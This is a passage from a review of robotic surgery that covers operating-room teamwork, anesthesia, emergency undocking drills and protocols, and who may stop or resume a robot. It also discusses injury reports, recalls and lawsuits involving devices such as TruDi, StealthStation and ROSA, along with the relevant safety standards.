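Clanahan and Awad cite studies that link poor communication in robotic surgery to longer operations and more blood loss, and weak teamwork to more near misses. Difficult operations may explain some of this, because they take longer, cause more blood loss and give people more to misunderstand.

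One common remedy is closed-loop communication, in which the person who receives a message repeats it back. If the surgeon says that the second arm must stay in place, the assistant repeats "second arm stays" before touching anything. The practice has improved information transfer in other parts of medicine, but Clanahan and Awad found no study that had explicitly tested it in robotic surgery.

The layout also affects who receives a warning. A warning that appears only in the surgeon's viewer may not reach the assistant who can see the cause, and a spoken warning from the anesthesiologist may not reach the surgeon. A robot that stops should therefore show the reason in the viewer and announce it aloud in the room.

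### The patient under the arms

The anesthesiologist can see the monitors but may not be able to reach the patient. Kapur and Kapur (2020), in *Robotic Surgery*, list the robot's bulk and the distance from the patient among the main difficulties of anesthesia for these operations. *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues* adds that the patient is hard to reposition once the robot is docked. The team should therefore check the patient's position, padding and breathing tube before docking.

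The patient often lies at a steep angle. Surgeons usually tilt the table head-down for pelvic operations, so that the bowel slides out of the way, and head-up for operations in the upper abdomen. *Survey of anesthesiologists’ practices related to steep Trendelenburg positioning in the USA* defines a steep head-down tilt as 25° to 45°. An unconscious patient can slide at that angle, and the docked instruments can then tear tissue, so the team needs restraints. The anesthesiologist also has to keep the patient's muscles relaxed until the instruments are out.

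Gas and tilt also affect the heart and lungs. According to Aceto, Galletta and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges for anaesthesia for robotic-assisted surgery in the elderly*, gas pressure in the abdomen can lower blood pressure and the amount of blood the heart pumps. A head-up tilt lowers both further, while a head-down tilt can raise blood pressure. The body also absorbs the gas, which is carbon dioxide. *Obesity is associated with decreased lung compliance and hypercapnia* explains that this makes the blood more acidic unless the anesthesiologist increases ventilation, which can also move the target in lung procedures.

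Inflating the abdomen occasionally triggers a reflex that slows the heart. *Temporary pacemaker insertion for severe bradycardia following pneumoperitoneum during robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* describes a 72-year-old man whose heart slowed severely because electrical signals stopped passing from its upper to its lower chambers. The team had to insert a temporary pacemaker. The report gives the rate of cardiac arrest in laparoscopic surgery as 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000.

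Releasing the gas and leveling the table can both help a patient whose blood pressure is falling, but the anesthesiologist can't safely do either without the surgeon. Releasing the gas removes the space the surgeon is working in. Anesthesiologists often control the table, but with most robots they can't change its tilt while the arms are docked.

### Emergency drills

If a patient's heart stops during robotic surgery, the team usually has to remove the robot before starting chest compressions. For *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) staged this emergency 18 times in the operating rooms of a Dresden hospital. They put a mannequin under surgical drapes, tilted it 45° head-down and docked a robot to it. Half the drills used da Vinci and half used Hugo.

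Six teams took part in each of three rounds of the drill. The first round was unannounced. The teams then had a debriefing, received a five-step flowchart, and repeated the drill the same day. The third round, also unannounced, took place three to five months later, with some people in different teams.

| Average result | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until undocking began | 18.5 seconds | 12.8 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
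| Time until chest compressions began | 58 seconds | 47 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Flowchart steps completed, out of five | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Most of the early mistakes were simple. In the first round, only two of the six teams communicated the emergency as the flowchart later required, and only two turned on the lights. In the third round, five teams communicated it that way and all six turned on the lights. The flowchart may have helped, but practice may have too, and there was no comparison group that practiced without the flowchart.

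Undocking took 21 seconds on average with da Vinci and 41 seconds with Hugo, yet the teams began compressions after about the same time, 48 seconds with da Vinci and 43 with Hugo. With only nine drills per robot, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in time to compressions runs from about 25 seconds in Hugo's favor to 15 seconds in da Vinci's. One reason for the similar times is that in five of the Hugo drills, someone began compressions when the instruments were out but one or two arms were still attached to ports.

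Starting early saves time but is dangerous if an instrument is still inside the patient. Hübler and colleagues prefer to wait until the robot is completely undocked, because this is easier to check than whether every instrument is out. This is a good principle for other safety rules too, since a slightly slower rule may be safer if nobody can misjudge whether its condition has been met.

Every team began compressions within two minutes. In a large study that Hübler and colleagues cite, 17.1% of patients survived when resuscitation began within two minutes, compared with 14.7% when it began later. But teams may take longer in a real emergency than in the drills. After ordinary operations, when they had a real patient to protect and weren't in a hurry, the same staff took an average of 4.0 minutes to undock da Vinci and 5.6 minutes to undock Hugo.

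Teams also improve when they drill emergency conversion to open surgery. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulations in which Zattoni and colleagues staged emergencies during robotic prostate removal. The time to convert fell by 55% over the simulations. Doing tasks in the wrong order contributed to 70% of the errors, and people or equipment getting in each other's way and loss of sterility contributed to half. Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, note that traditional robotic training rarely covers who should do what.

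Evidence from real patients is scarce. Hübler and colleagues found only two published reports of resuscitation during robotic surgery. Records of such emergencies rarely include the exact time between the heart stopping and the first compression.

### Protocols for undocking

Many surgeons may not know of any protocol for a cardiac arrest during robotic surgery. In *The preparedness of urologists to manage cardiopulmonary arrest during robot-assisted surgery*, Wang, Khanmammadova and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 urologists, of whom 78% had no formal training for such an arrest and 80% knew of no protocol at their hospital. If one occurred during pelvic surgery, 82% said they would undock the robot, 90% would release the gas, 88% would remove the instruments and 80% would level the table. The sample, recruited through social media and conferences, is probably unusual, because these arrests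 are rare and all but four respondents had witnessed one.

Some hospitals have emergency protocols. Clanahan and Awad describe one at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis that gives each role its own column of tasks. In a severe bleed, the surgeon and bedside assistant try to control the bleeding with the robot's instruments while the circulating nurse calls for help and the anesthesia team checks that it can give blood quickly.

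*Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, October 2026) is the broadest published attempt at a common protocol. In this Delphi study, 52 experts from ten countries voted on statements over several rounds, and 37 statements reached the 80% agreement needed to pass.

The surgeon should declare the emergency aloud and specify which arms to remove, and the team should repeat which arm stays. An arm that is controlling bleeding should stay until someone has controlled the bleeding another way. All 40 experts who voted on this recommendation agreed, although an earlier version had failed because it required the team to insert an extra port first. If the bleeding is beyond control or the heart or breathing is failing, the bedside team should remove the instruments as soon as the console surgeon explicitly tells them to. The anesthesiologist should lead the resuscitation,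 and a trained assistant may open the abdomen before the surgeon has scrubbed in.

The experts who voted on the protocol included two anesthesiologists but no scrub or circulating nurses, so surgeons largely decided what their colleagues should do. About a third of the experts had never experienced an emergency undocking. They voted on each step but not on the order of the steps, which was the main source of errors in Zattoni's drills. They also didn't settle who coordinates the sequence, or who takes over if the person responsible for a step is unavailable. Ryan and colleagues say hospitals should not adopt the protocol until researchers have tested it.

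### Who may do what

The table covers these findings and the robots described earlier. "Documented" means that people or machines already do this, in hospitals unless otherwise noted. "Proposal" means that someone has recommended it, and "gap" means that neither the studies nor the published protocols settle it, although individual hospitals may have their own rules. The panel is the group of experts Ryan and colleagues consulted.

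| Action | Surgeon | Anesthesiologist | Bedside staff and company specialist | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve plan | Documented: approves it (Mako) | Gap | Documented: specialist may draft it (Mako) | Documented in the laboratory: proposes cuts and waits (kidney robot) |
| Start | Documented: guides the saw (Mako) | Proposal: confirms the breathing tube's position before docking | Documented: specialist starts the cutting sequence and unlocks the arm (Mako) | Documented: blocks cutting outside the boundary (Mako) |
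| Stop | Documented: presses a button (ROBODOC) | Gap: can ask, but has no agreed right to order it | Documented in the laboratory: assistant can disconnect the arms (kidney robot) | Documented: stops on high force (ROBODOC) or vibration (Mako) |
| Resume | Documented: only the surgeon can re-enable movement (ROBODOC) | Proposal: confirms that the patient is ready | Documented: specialist restarts the system after a fault (Mako) | Documented: cannot restart itself (ROBODOC) |
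| Change plan | Documented: decides (Mako) | Gap | Documented: specialist enters the change (Mako) | Documented in animals: recommends a new plan (STAR) |
| Release gas | Gap: most surveyed urologists would want it in a cardiac arrest | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Undock | Proposal: declares it and names the arms (panel) | Documented in drills: leads the response to a cardiac arrest | Documented in drills: remove the arms | Documented: some carts cannot move while an arm is docked |
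| Convert to open surgery | Documented: decides (bone and spine robots) | Gap | Proposal: trained assistant may open the abdomen first (panel) | Documented: offers to end its part after a stop (ROBODOC) |

The most surprising gap is that neither the panel's 37 statements nor the five steps of the Dresden flowchart mention releasing the gas, which nine in ten of the surveyed urologists would do in a cardiac arrest. In an emergency, each team member might assume that someone else has opened the valve.

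### When blood pressure falls

A simple rule would fill several of these gaps: anyone, including the robot, may stop the operation, but only the surgeon may resume it. Suppose a future robot is removing a gallbladder under supervised autonomy. The patient lies head-up. One robotic arm holds the gallbladder and liver out of the way while another cuts. The patient's average blood pressure falls from 80 to 50 mmHg, and the anesthesiologist calls a stop.

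The first half of the rule works well here because the surgeon at the console could not see the monitor, and the anesthesiologist can stop the cut without knowing the cause. If the reading is wrong, the team has lost perhaps a minute.

But everyone must agree on what "stop" means. Here, the cutting arm should hold still with its energy off while the other arm keeps its grip on the tissue. Permission to stop the robot should therefore not include permission to remove its instruments.

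The team's next step depends on the cause. A very slow pulse suggests the reflex from inflating the abdomen, so someone should release the gas at once. A fast pulse suggests bleeding. In that case, the gas pressure may be slowing blood loss from a vein, and releasing the gas would also take away the surgeon's view. The surgeon should look for blood while the anesthesiologist checks the heart rhythm and begins treatment. A clear picture doesn't rule out bleeding, because blood may collect where the camera can't see it.

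The second half of the rule causes trouble if the team needs to level the table, because the holding arm must first release the tissue, which requires the stopped robot to move. The surgeon can do this from the console, but the panel also wants the surgeon to scrub and go to the bedside during a controlled undocking. If the surgeon leaves before releasing the tissue, a strict rule would prevent anyone else from doing it. In the Dresden drills, compressions began after an average of 46 seconds across all rounds, so waiting another 15 seconds for permission would add about a third to that time. The surgeon should therefore release the tissue before leaving the console or name someone else who may do it.

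Now suppose that the team releases the gas and the blood pressure recovers. The surgeon wants to finish the operation but has the least direct view of whether the patient is stable. Surgeons also disagree about when to continue. Wang and colleagues asked what to do after a patient recovers from a cardiac arrest during kidney surgery with the blood supply clamped. Half would use the robot only to make sure the patient was stable, while 28% would go on with the planned operation. (They could choose more than one answer.)

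The automated step should resume only after the anesthesiologist agrees and the robot has measured the liver's position again. However, the anesthesiologist should not be able to veto manual control, because the surgeon may need it immediately to stop a bleed.

The simple rule should therefore be changed so that anyone may stop an automated step, the surgeon may take manual control at any time, and a named deputy may release tissue if the surgeon can't. Automated work should resume only when both the surgeon and the person who can check the cause of the stop agree. Researchers could test these changes in a drill like the Dresden team's, measuring how long it takes to make the patient safe and how often someone wrongly resumes the automated step.

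### Should everyone see the AI's advice?

AI could give the whole team information that only one person has today. Granados and colleagues argue in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* that this would help nurses and assistants speak up, because they could point to data instead of challenging a surgeon's judgment with their own. But Granados and colleagues warn that "surgeon authority may be diluted" if a decision comes from a model.

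The article proposes leaving decisions to the surgeon. The AI would offer options for the next step, each with an estimated chance of success. The surgeon would choose one or change it, and the system would then send each team member the relevant instructions. Prokar Dasgupta, who co-wrote the article, told epocrates that showing AI insights differently according to role would preserve a clear chain of authority and make it clearer who is liable for a mistake.

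Russell Taylor, who helped develop ROBODOC, puts more weight on shared understanding. According to the summary of his commentary on *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, people and robots need a common awareness of the situation, clear communication of the surgeon's intentions, and models of the patient that keep the robot within protective boundaries. Team members can share this understanding without having equal authority. A nurse who knows that the surgeon intends to clip the artery next can notice that the robot is heading for the bile duct and still leave the decision to the surgeon.

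Warnings have the strongest case for being shared with the whole team. A surgeon at the console already misses much of what happens in the room, and filtering information by role could keep colleagues from catching what the surgeon overlooks. If the robot's registration is in doubt, the assistant and the specialist need to know, because one of them may have seen someone bump the tracker.

Sharing information won't by itself make people speak up. The Mako specialists often knew more about the robot than the surgeon did but still chose their words carefully. Shared advice can also create false agreement, because if five people read the same wrong recommendation, their agreement is no more evidence than one person's opinion. The nurse is a more useful check if she looks at the patient before the screen.

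A team in an emergency can't follow two leaders, and the leader isn't always the surgeon. In the Dresden drills, the anesthesiologist led the response to the cardiac arrest, while Hübler and colleagues say the surgeon would lead in a severe bleed. A system that always waited for the surgeon to choose an option would hinder the team during a cardiac arrest. It would be better for the system to show warnings and measurements to everyone, but send instructions only after the team has declared aloud who is leading. No experiment has yet compared this with showing the AI's advice only to the surgeon.

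## Injury reports, recalls and lawsuits

Evidence of harm to patients comes mostly from reports to regulators, recall notices and court filings. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Each report records a suspicion, since the filer doesn't have to establish the cause first.

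### The TruDi case

TruDi is a navigation display for sinus surgery. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had sold it for about three years before announcing in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, in most cases after TruDi allegedly showed the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after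 damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon, Marc Dean, had operated on both, using a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Erin Ralph, who had her operation in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean and that damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to a clot and a stroke. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. According to her lawyer, Dean's records show that he did not realize how close he was to the artery. If so, he failed to notice a large position error, but a court order keeps the records confidential and Reuters could not check them. In May 2023, Donna Fernihough's carotid artery allegedly burst during surgery, and she had a stroke the same day.

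Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned of unresolved problems, and that the company set "as a goal only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology". Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Acclarent was measuring, because software that labels 80% of the anatomy correctly is very different from software that shows the instrument in the right place 80% of the time.

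Dean began consulting for Acclarent in 2014 and received more than $550,000 from the company through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. Both suits were continuing in February 2026, and no outcome appears to have been made public since. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) cites a January 2025 motion in which Ralph asked the court to compel Dean, who is not a party to her suit, to hand over evidence.

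It is also unclear how the AI could have caused a wrong instrument position. Acclarent said machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon had chosen. Johnson & Johnson Medical's instructions for use, *TruDi Navigation System IFU*, list these functions under planning, separately from registration and navigation. If the AI did nothing else, it could have drawn a bad route, but a wrong instrument position would point to a fault in registration, tracking or tool calibration. However, the manual doesn't show how the code works, and the update that added AI may have changed other parts of the software.

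TruDi had at least one position fault that probably had little to do with AI. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a curette (a scraping instrument) whose tip could appear in the wrong place on the screen. The California Department of Public Health lists 141 affected units. A fault tied to one instrument is more likely to lie in its calibration than in a model that labels anatomy. The recall doesn't obviously explain the strokes, because the lawsuits describe balloon procedures.

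### Why the before-and-after comparison proves little

Reports about TruDi rose from about three a year to about 25 after the update. If surgeons also used it nine times as often, the number of reports per operation hardly changed. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, and use of a new device can grow quickly.

The injury reports alone are even harder to interpret because there are so few. If surgeons used TruDi at the same rate in the three years before the update and the four years after it, and the risk per operation did not change, there would be about a 2% chance that at most one of the 11 injuries fell in the earlier period. If they used it three times as often after the update, that chance would be about 32%.

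Once a device has a reputation for a fault, people may also report problems that they would previously have ignored, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. None of this shows that the AI was safe. The increase in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much of the increase the AI caused, if any.

The manufacturer could help by publishing the number of operations performed with each software version, with and without the AI functions. Even that might not settle the question, because serious injuries are rare. If 1 in 10,000 operations without AI caused a serious injury and the AI doubled the risk, researchers would need about 235,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

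They could learn more quickly by measuring position errors, which occur in every operation. *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (Allen, Talmadge and Citardi, 2024) reports such measurements for TruDi in 20 patients in late 2022, after Acclarent had added AI to it. The surgeon saved the display when the instrument tip was resting against a recognizable structure, usually bone. TruDi logs everything it does, so the team could replay each moment and measure the gap between the displayed tip and that structure.

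The mean error over 98 measurements was 0.93 mm. About 80% of the errors were 1 mm or less, but some reached 3 mm. That 80% is unrelated to the alleged accuracy goal. The mean error was 0.81 mm when a senior surgeon registered the patient and 1.5 mm when a trainee did, so any comparison of software versions would have to account for who did the registration.

With errors this variable, a study that took one measurement from each of about 26 patients per software version would have an 80% chance of detecting a half-millimetre difference in average error. A study that small would still miss a rare fault that misplaces the tip by a centimetre.

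Allen and colleagues did not test a version without AI, so their results can't show whether the update made TruDi less accurate. Investigators could apply the same method to logs from older versions and from the operations in which patients were injured, if those logs still exist. They would need the manufacturer's cooperation or a court order, because the software for viewing the logs is not on sale and the study's data came from engineers at Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company.

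### Fourteen years of reports on robotic surgery

A rising count of reports can be misleading in robotic surgery. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to sort the reports that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013, then checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period, controlling the robots manually.

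The table shows the main types of malfunction and how often the team then switched to surgery without the robot. One report can appear in several rows.

| Malfunction | Reports | Share of all reports | Reports in which the team switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 2.4% |
| Electrical arcing or damaged instrument covers | 1,111 | 10.5% | 1.6% |
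| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 61.6% |
| Loss of video or blurred images | 275 | 2.6% | 52.7% |

The 1,078 reports of unintended operation include instruments that would not open or that the robot did not recognize, as well as instruments that moved without a command, so the number of uncontrolled movements is lower. The reports included 52 injuries and two deaths. The paper's abstract gives the share of such reports as 8.6%, which doesn't match the count. That figure may be a copying error, because 8.6% is the share of these cases in which the team switched to another technique.

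A system error usually meant that the robot had detected a fault and stopped. In that sense the pause rule worked, but the team often couldn't continue with the robot. Besides switching, teams restarted the robot in 43% of system errors and rescheduled the operation in 25%, with some cases counted in more than one category.

The number of reports per year rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations rose tenfold. But the rate of reported injuries and deaths was roughly stable from 2007 onward, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that part of the late rise in malfunction reports came from a change in the manufacturer's reporting practices in 2012 and from publicity about robotic safety in 2013.

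Many malfunctions never reach the FDA's database. It contains malfunction reports for 0.46% of operations, whereas hospitals that published their own records found malfunctions in an average of 3%. If those hospitals are typical, the FDA receives reports of roughly one malfunction in six.

No newer study seems to combine such a broad count with the number of operations. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a July 2026 review by Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, still relies on the 2000–2013 figures. It converts them into about 8.3 injuries and deaths per 1,000 hours at the console, but the correct rate would be about 0.3, using the review's own assumption that a routine operation takes 2.5 hours.

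The review also covers 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021. Negligent surgery was the most common allegation, and defendants won 78% of the cases from 2014 onward. Keenan and colleagues conclude that most claims concern human error, not device malfunction. But malpractice suits are mainly about the conduct of doctors and hospitals, so this doesn't mean devices are rarely at fault. Patients who blame the device may sue the manufacturer instead, as Ralph did.

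### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are stronger evidence of a fault than individual reports, because the company has accepted that something needs correcting. A recall can mean taking the device out of use, updating its software or sending a warning letter.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. Each combination of a device and a recall number counts as one recall, so a single fault that affected five devices could count five times.

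The most widely quoted result is that 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorization, about twice the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. That percentage is a share of recalls, and companies recalled only about 3.4% of the AI devices in their first year. The comparison with other devices may exaggerate the problem because many AI devices were still new when the study ended. Any later recalls had not happened yet, which makes early recalls a larger share of the total. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

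A more recent study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), used different matching rules and found fewer recalls. It counted 43 recalled devices among 903 that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. It also combined FDA reports with safety notices from 18 European countries to classify each device's problems. The most common category among recalled devices was usage, which includes using the software in ways the manufacturer did not expect, and it applied to 12 of the 43.

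Ren and colleagues recorded which problems had been reported with each device, but not which problems led to its recall. Their data therefore don't support their claim that usage problems most often triggered recalls. A manufacturer may also describe a confusing screen as a user's mistake.

Both studies suggest that testing matters. In the 2026 study, companies recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. But clinical performance studies may be more common for some kinds of device, so testing may not explain the whole difference. More than three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, so neither study gives a recall rate for surgical robots.

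### Wrong positions on the screen

Recall notices for surgical navigation often describe the fault, which makes them more useful for working out which safeguard failed. Several concern StealthStation, a Medtronic navigation system that surgeons use in brain operations. According to Fierce Biotech's *Medtronic faces another Class I recall of its StealthStation surgical navigation software*, the software has had a handful of recalls in the FDA's most serious class since its clearance in 2017.

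Three of these faults could have taken an instrument outside its tolerance without any error in the registration:

- **A plan that moved:** if the user switched to a different reference scan, the surgical plan could shift, and switching back did not restore it. The FDA's *Medtronic Navigation Inc. Recalls StealthStation S8 Application Version 2.0 and 2.0.1* covers 2,109 US devices from 2023 and reports no injuries.
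- **A depth gauge out of step:** during a biopsy, the gauge could show a different needle position from the rest of the screen. The FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Synergy Cranial and StealthStation S7 Cranial Software* covers 943 US devices from 2021.
- **A missing digit:** the distance to the target could appear with a digit missing, so that 72 mm might look like 7 mm. The FDA warned that surgeons could then set the mechanical depth stop too short or too long.

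Engineers can measure a tracker's typical error and add it to the error budget, but they can't do this for faults like a missing digit, because the errors they cause have no typical size. The tolerance calculation assumes that the software displays what it has calculated, and engineers have to test that assumption separately.

A robot can also move to the wrong position by itself. Zimmer Biomet recalled software for ROSA Brain, a robotic arm that positions instruments for brain surgery, because the software could put the arm in the wrong place. Chief Healthcare Executive's *FDA Identifies Robotic Surgery Software Recall as Class I* reports five complaints and one injured patient but does not explain the software fault.

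### A pause that led to a wrong restart

A later version of the same robot provides the clearest example of a failed pause rule. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall ROSA One 3.1 Brain application* (2021) describes a fault that appeared only after an interruption:

1. The team registers the patient, and the robot then shuts down, either unexpectedly or because someone turns it off.
2. After the restart, the surgeon releases the pedal while the arm is moving to its planned path, so the arm stops.
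3. The screen offers three options: return the arm to its home position, move it clear, or continue.
4. If the surgeon chooses to move it clear, the robot asks for a calibration without an instrument attached.
5. If the surgeon completes the calibration and presses start, the arm drives to the wrong path.

The surgeon could therefore follow every on-screen instruction and still send the arm to the wrong place. The company had received three complaints, and the fault had led to an inaccurately placed electrode. The recall covered 119 robots in the United States and 55 elsewhere.

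Until it could update the software, Zimmer Biomet told users to close the calibration window by pressing "undo", and sent a laminated warning label to attach to the robot. This safeguard was weak because it relied on someone remembering an exception to the robot's instructions just after an unexpected shutdown. A better restart procedure would require a check against a known landmark before the arm could move. Engineers should also test how the robot handles one interruption after another, because testing either one alone would have missed this fault.

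### When people could have caught the error

*Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* covers 265 events from August 2017 to November 2021. Of these, 163 involved misplaced screws, of which 25 led to another operation and 14 to nerve injury. In 58 events, someone noticed the imprecision before placing a screw.

Surgeons probably catch more of these errors than the reported share of about a quarter, because they have less reason to report an error that they corrected before it did any harm. In the misplaced-screw events, the surgeon usually did not stop the error in time, but the reports rarely show whether a reasonable check would have revealed it.

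In a 2017 safety notice relayed by the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2017), the FDA recommended checking landmarks repeatedly throughout the operation. It also advised surgeons to stop relying on the navigation system if it still seems inaccurate after troubleshooting. Landmark checks could have revealed the fault with TruDi's curette. But they could easily miss StealthStation's shifted plan, because the instrument would still appear in the right place on the scan even though the target was misplaced.

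People can also respond badly after a robot has stopped correctly. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a heart or chest operation in which an electronic part failed and the robot reported an unrecoverable error. The surgeon continued with the camera operated by hand instead of switching to another technique. The operation became very long, gas leaked from the patient's body, and the patient was injured. The surgeon's decision was only part of the cause, because poor training and inadequate troubleshooting procedures also contributed.

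### How often the record is too thin

For the two TruDi strokes, the public record doesn't show which safeguard failed. The display may have been wrong, or the surgeon may have misjudged the anatomy despite an accurate display. Keenan and colleagues list a similarly unclear case that settled for $700,000. A patient's liver was cut during gallbladder surgery after a robotic arm reportedly moved by itself. The claim alleged both a malfunction and improper use, and the settlement didn't determine which was to blame.

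Missing information is common in larger collections too. When Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 86 death reports by hand, 27 (31%) gave no usable cause, nor did 77 of 410 injury reports (19%). Another 43 death reports attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery, but manufacturers and distributors, who have an interest in that explanation, submitted about 98% of all reports in the study.

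Reports about AI are harder still to interpret. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. AI may also have been involved in some of the other 92%, because a surgeon who sees an instrument in the wrong place on the screen usually can't tell whether a model made a mistake or someone bumped a tracker, and may report only that the display was inaccurate.

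## What regulators, standards and professional bodies require

Few formal rules specify how many millimetres of error a surgical robot may have, or which events must make it stop. Most require the manufacturer to set its own limits, justify them and keep the evidence. The rules cover the people in the operating room even less, because device regulators mainly oversee manufacturers.

### Accuracy

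ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires the manufacturer to list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduce the risk, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer has to set the criteria for acceptable risk in advance, but the standard doesn't prescribe them.

Two manufacturers can therefore follow ISO 14971 and accept very different risks. With the example error budget and a nerve on one side of the tool, 2.5 mm of clearance gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the nerve, and 3 mm gives about 1 in 10,000. Either risk could be acceptable if the manufacturer can justify it.

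ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Safer design comes first, then protective measures such as automatic stops, then warnings and training. The laminated label that Zimmer Biomet sent to users of its ROSA One brain robot belongs to the third and weakest group.

Surgical robots also have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-77, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2019). It sets two requirements for "essential performance", the performance that safety depends on. The robot must not create an unacceptable risk if the information needed for surgery gets worse, as when the camera picture blurs, or if its control of the instruments gets worse. The manufacturer decides which risks are unacceptable in its risk analysis.

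*Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) reports that the standard includes no methods for testing accuracy and no requirements specific to image guidance or autonomy. Chinzei, who led the project and wrote during the final stages of drafting, argued that engineers needed more experience with autonomous robots before a mandatory standard could cover them.

The standard also covers only robots whose instruments enter the body. Chinzei's table lists ROSA as outside the scope when it only points to a target in the brain, although the manufacturer may choose to follow the standard. Such a robot can still cause serious harm, because the surgeon may put an electrode wherever the arm points.

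ASTM's *Standard Practice for Measurement of Positional Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* (F2554, 2022) describes how to test how accurately a system locates points with a pointer. Testers report both bias, the consistent error, and precision, the spread between repeated measurements. This makes it easier to compare systems, but the standard doesn't set a pass mark.

The system is also static during the test, so the results don't show how far a drill bends under load or how well a robot follows a moving liver. The test measures points, which have no orientation, so it can miss a tilted drill guide. A 5° tilt can use up half the room in a narrow pedicle. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Measurement of Positional Accuracy of Computer Assisted Surgical Systems* (2018), the previous version, left cutting, drilling and milling to later standards. The current version includes the warning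 that "testing a subsystem does not mean that the whole system has been tested", which applies to many published accuracy figures.

### Stopping and supervision

IEC 80601-2-77 comes closest to a pause rule in its definition of a protective stop, "a cessation of motion as a risk control measure" after which the robot can still help the team resume. A person or the software can trigger the stop, and the robot can turn off the instrument's energy at the same time if safety requires it. An annex compares the protective stop with an emergency stop. ROBODOC's designers made a similar distinction by letting the robot either freeze or lose power.

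Another annex gives equations for stopping performance and minimum distances. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance rather than requirements. The definition also doesn't specify who may let the robot resume.

The general standard for medical electrical equipment allows a safeguard called continuous activation, in which the operator watches a moving machine and reacts to danger. A surgeon looking at the camera picture can't also watch the arms outside the patient. According to Chinzei, the standard for surgical robots (IEC 80601-2-77) therefore lets an assistant surgeon or nurse watch them. Safety then depends on several people, and a nurse can only do this if she has a way to stop the arms and the team accepts that she may use it.

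For more autonomous machines, there is only a technical report, IEC TR 60601-4-1, which manufacturers don't have to follow. The report defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention" (IEC, 2017). It divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and a machine can have a different degree of autonomy in each. It also discusses whether operators can keep track of the situation, react in time and detect a malfunction.

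In Chinzei's view, its most important message is that more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more risk. A robot that autonomously moves only a camera may be safer than a hot instrument under a surgeon's direct control. But autonomy can create new ways for a known hazard to arise, for example if the supervisor loses track of what the robot is doing.

A new edition of IEC 80601-2-77 is in preparation. A 2023 amendment only updated references and terms, according to the German standards body DIN. DIN's *IEC/DIS 80601-2-77* (2026) shows that a full draft was open for public comment until 28 August. The scope published by IEC (2026) adds a note on equipment for planning and visualization during surgery but doesn't mention autonomy. Individual clauses could still cover autonomy.

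### Getting a robot onto the US market

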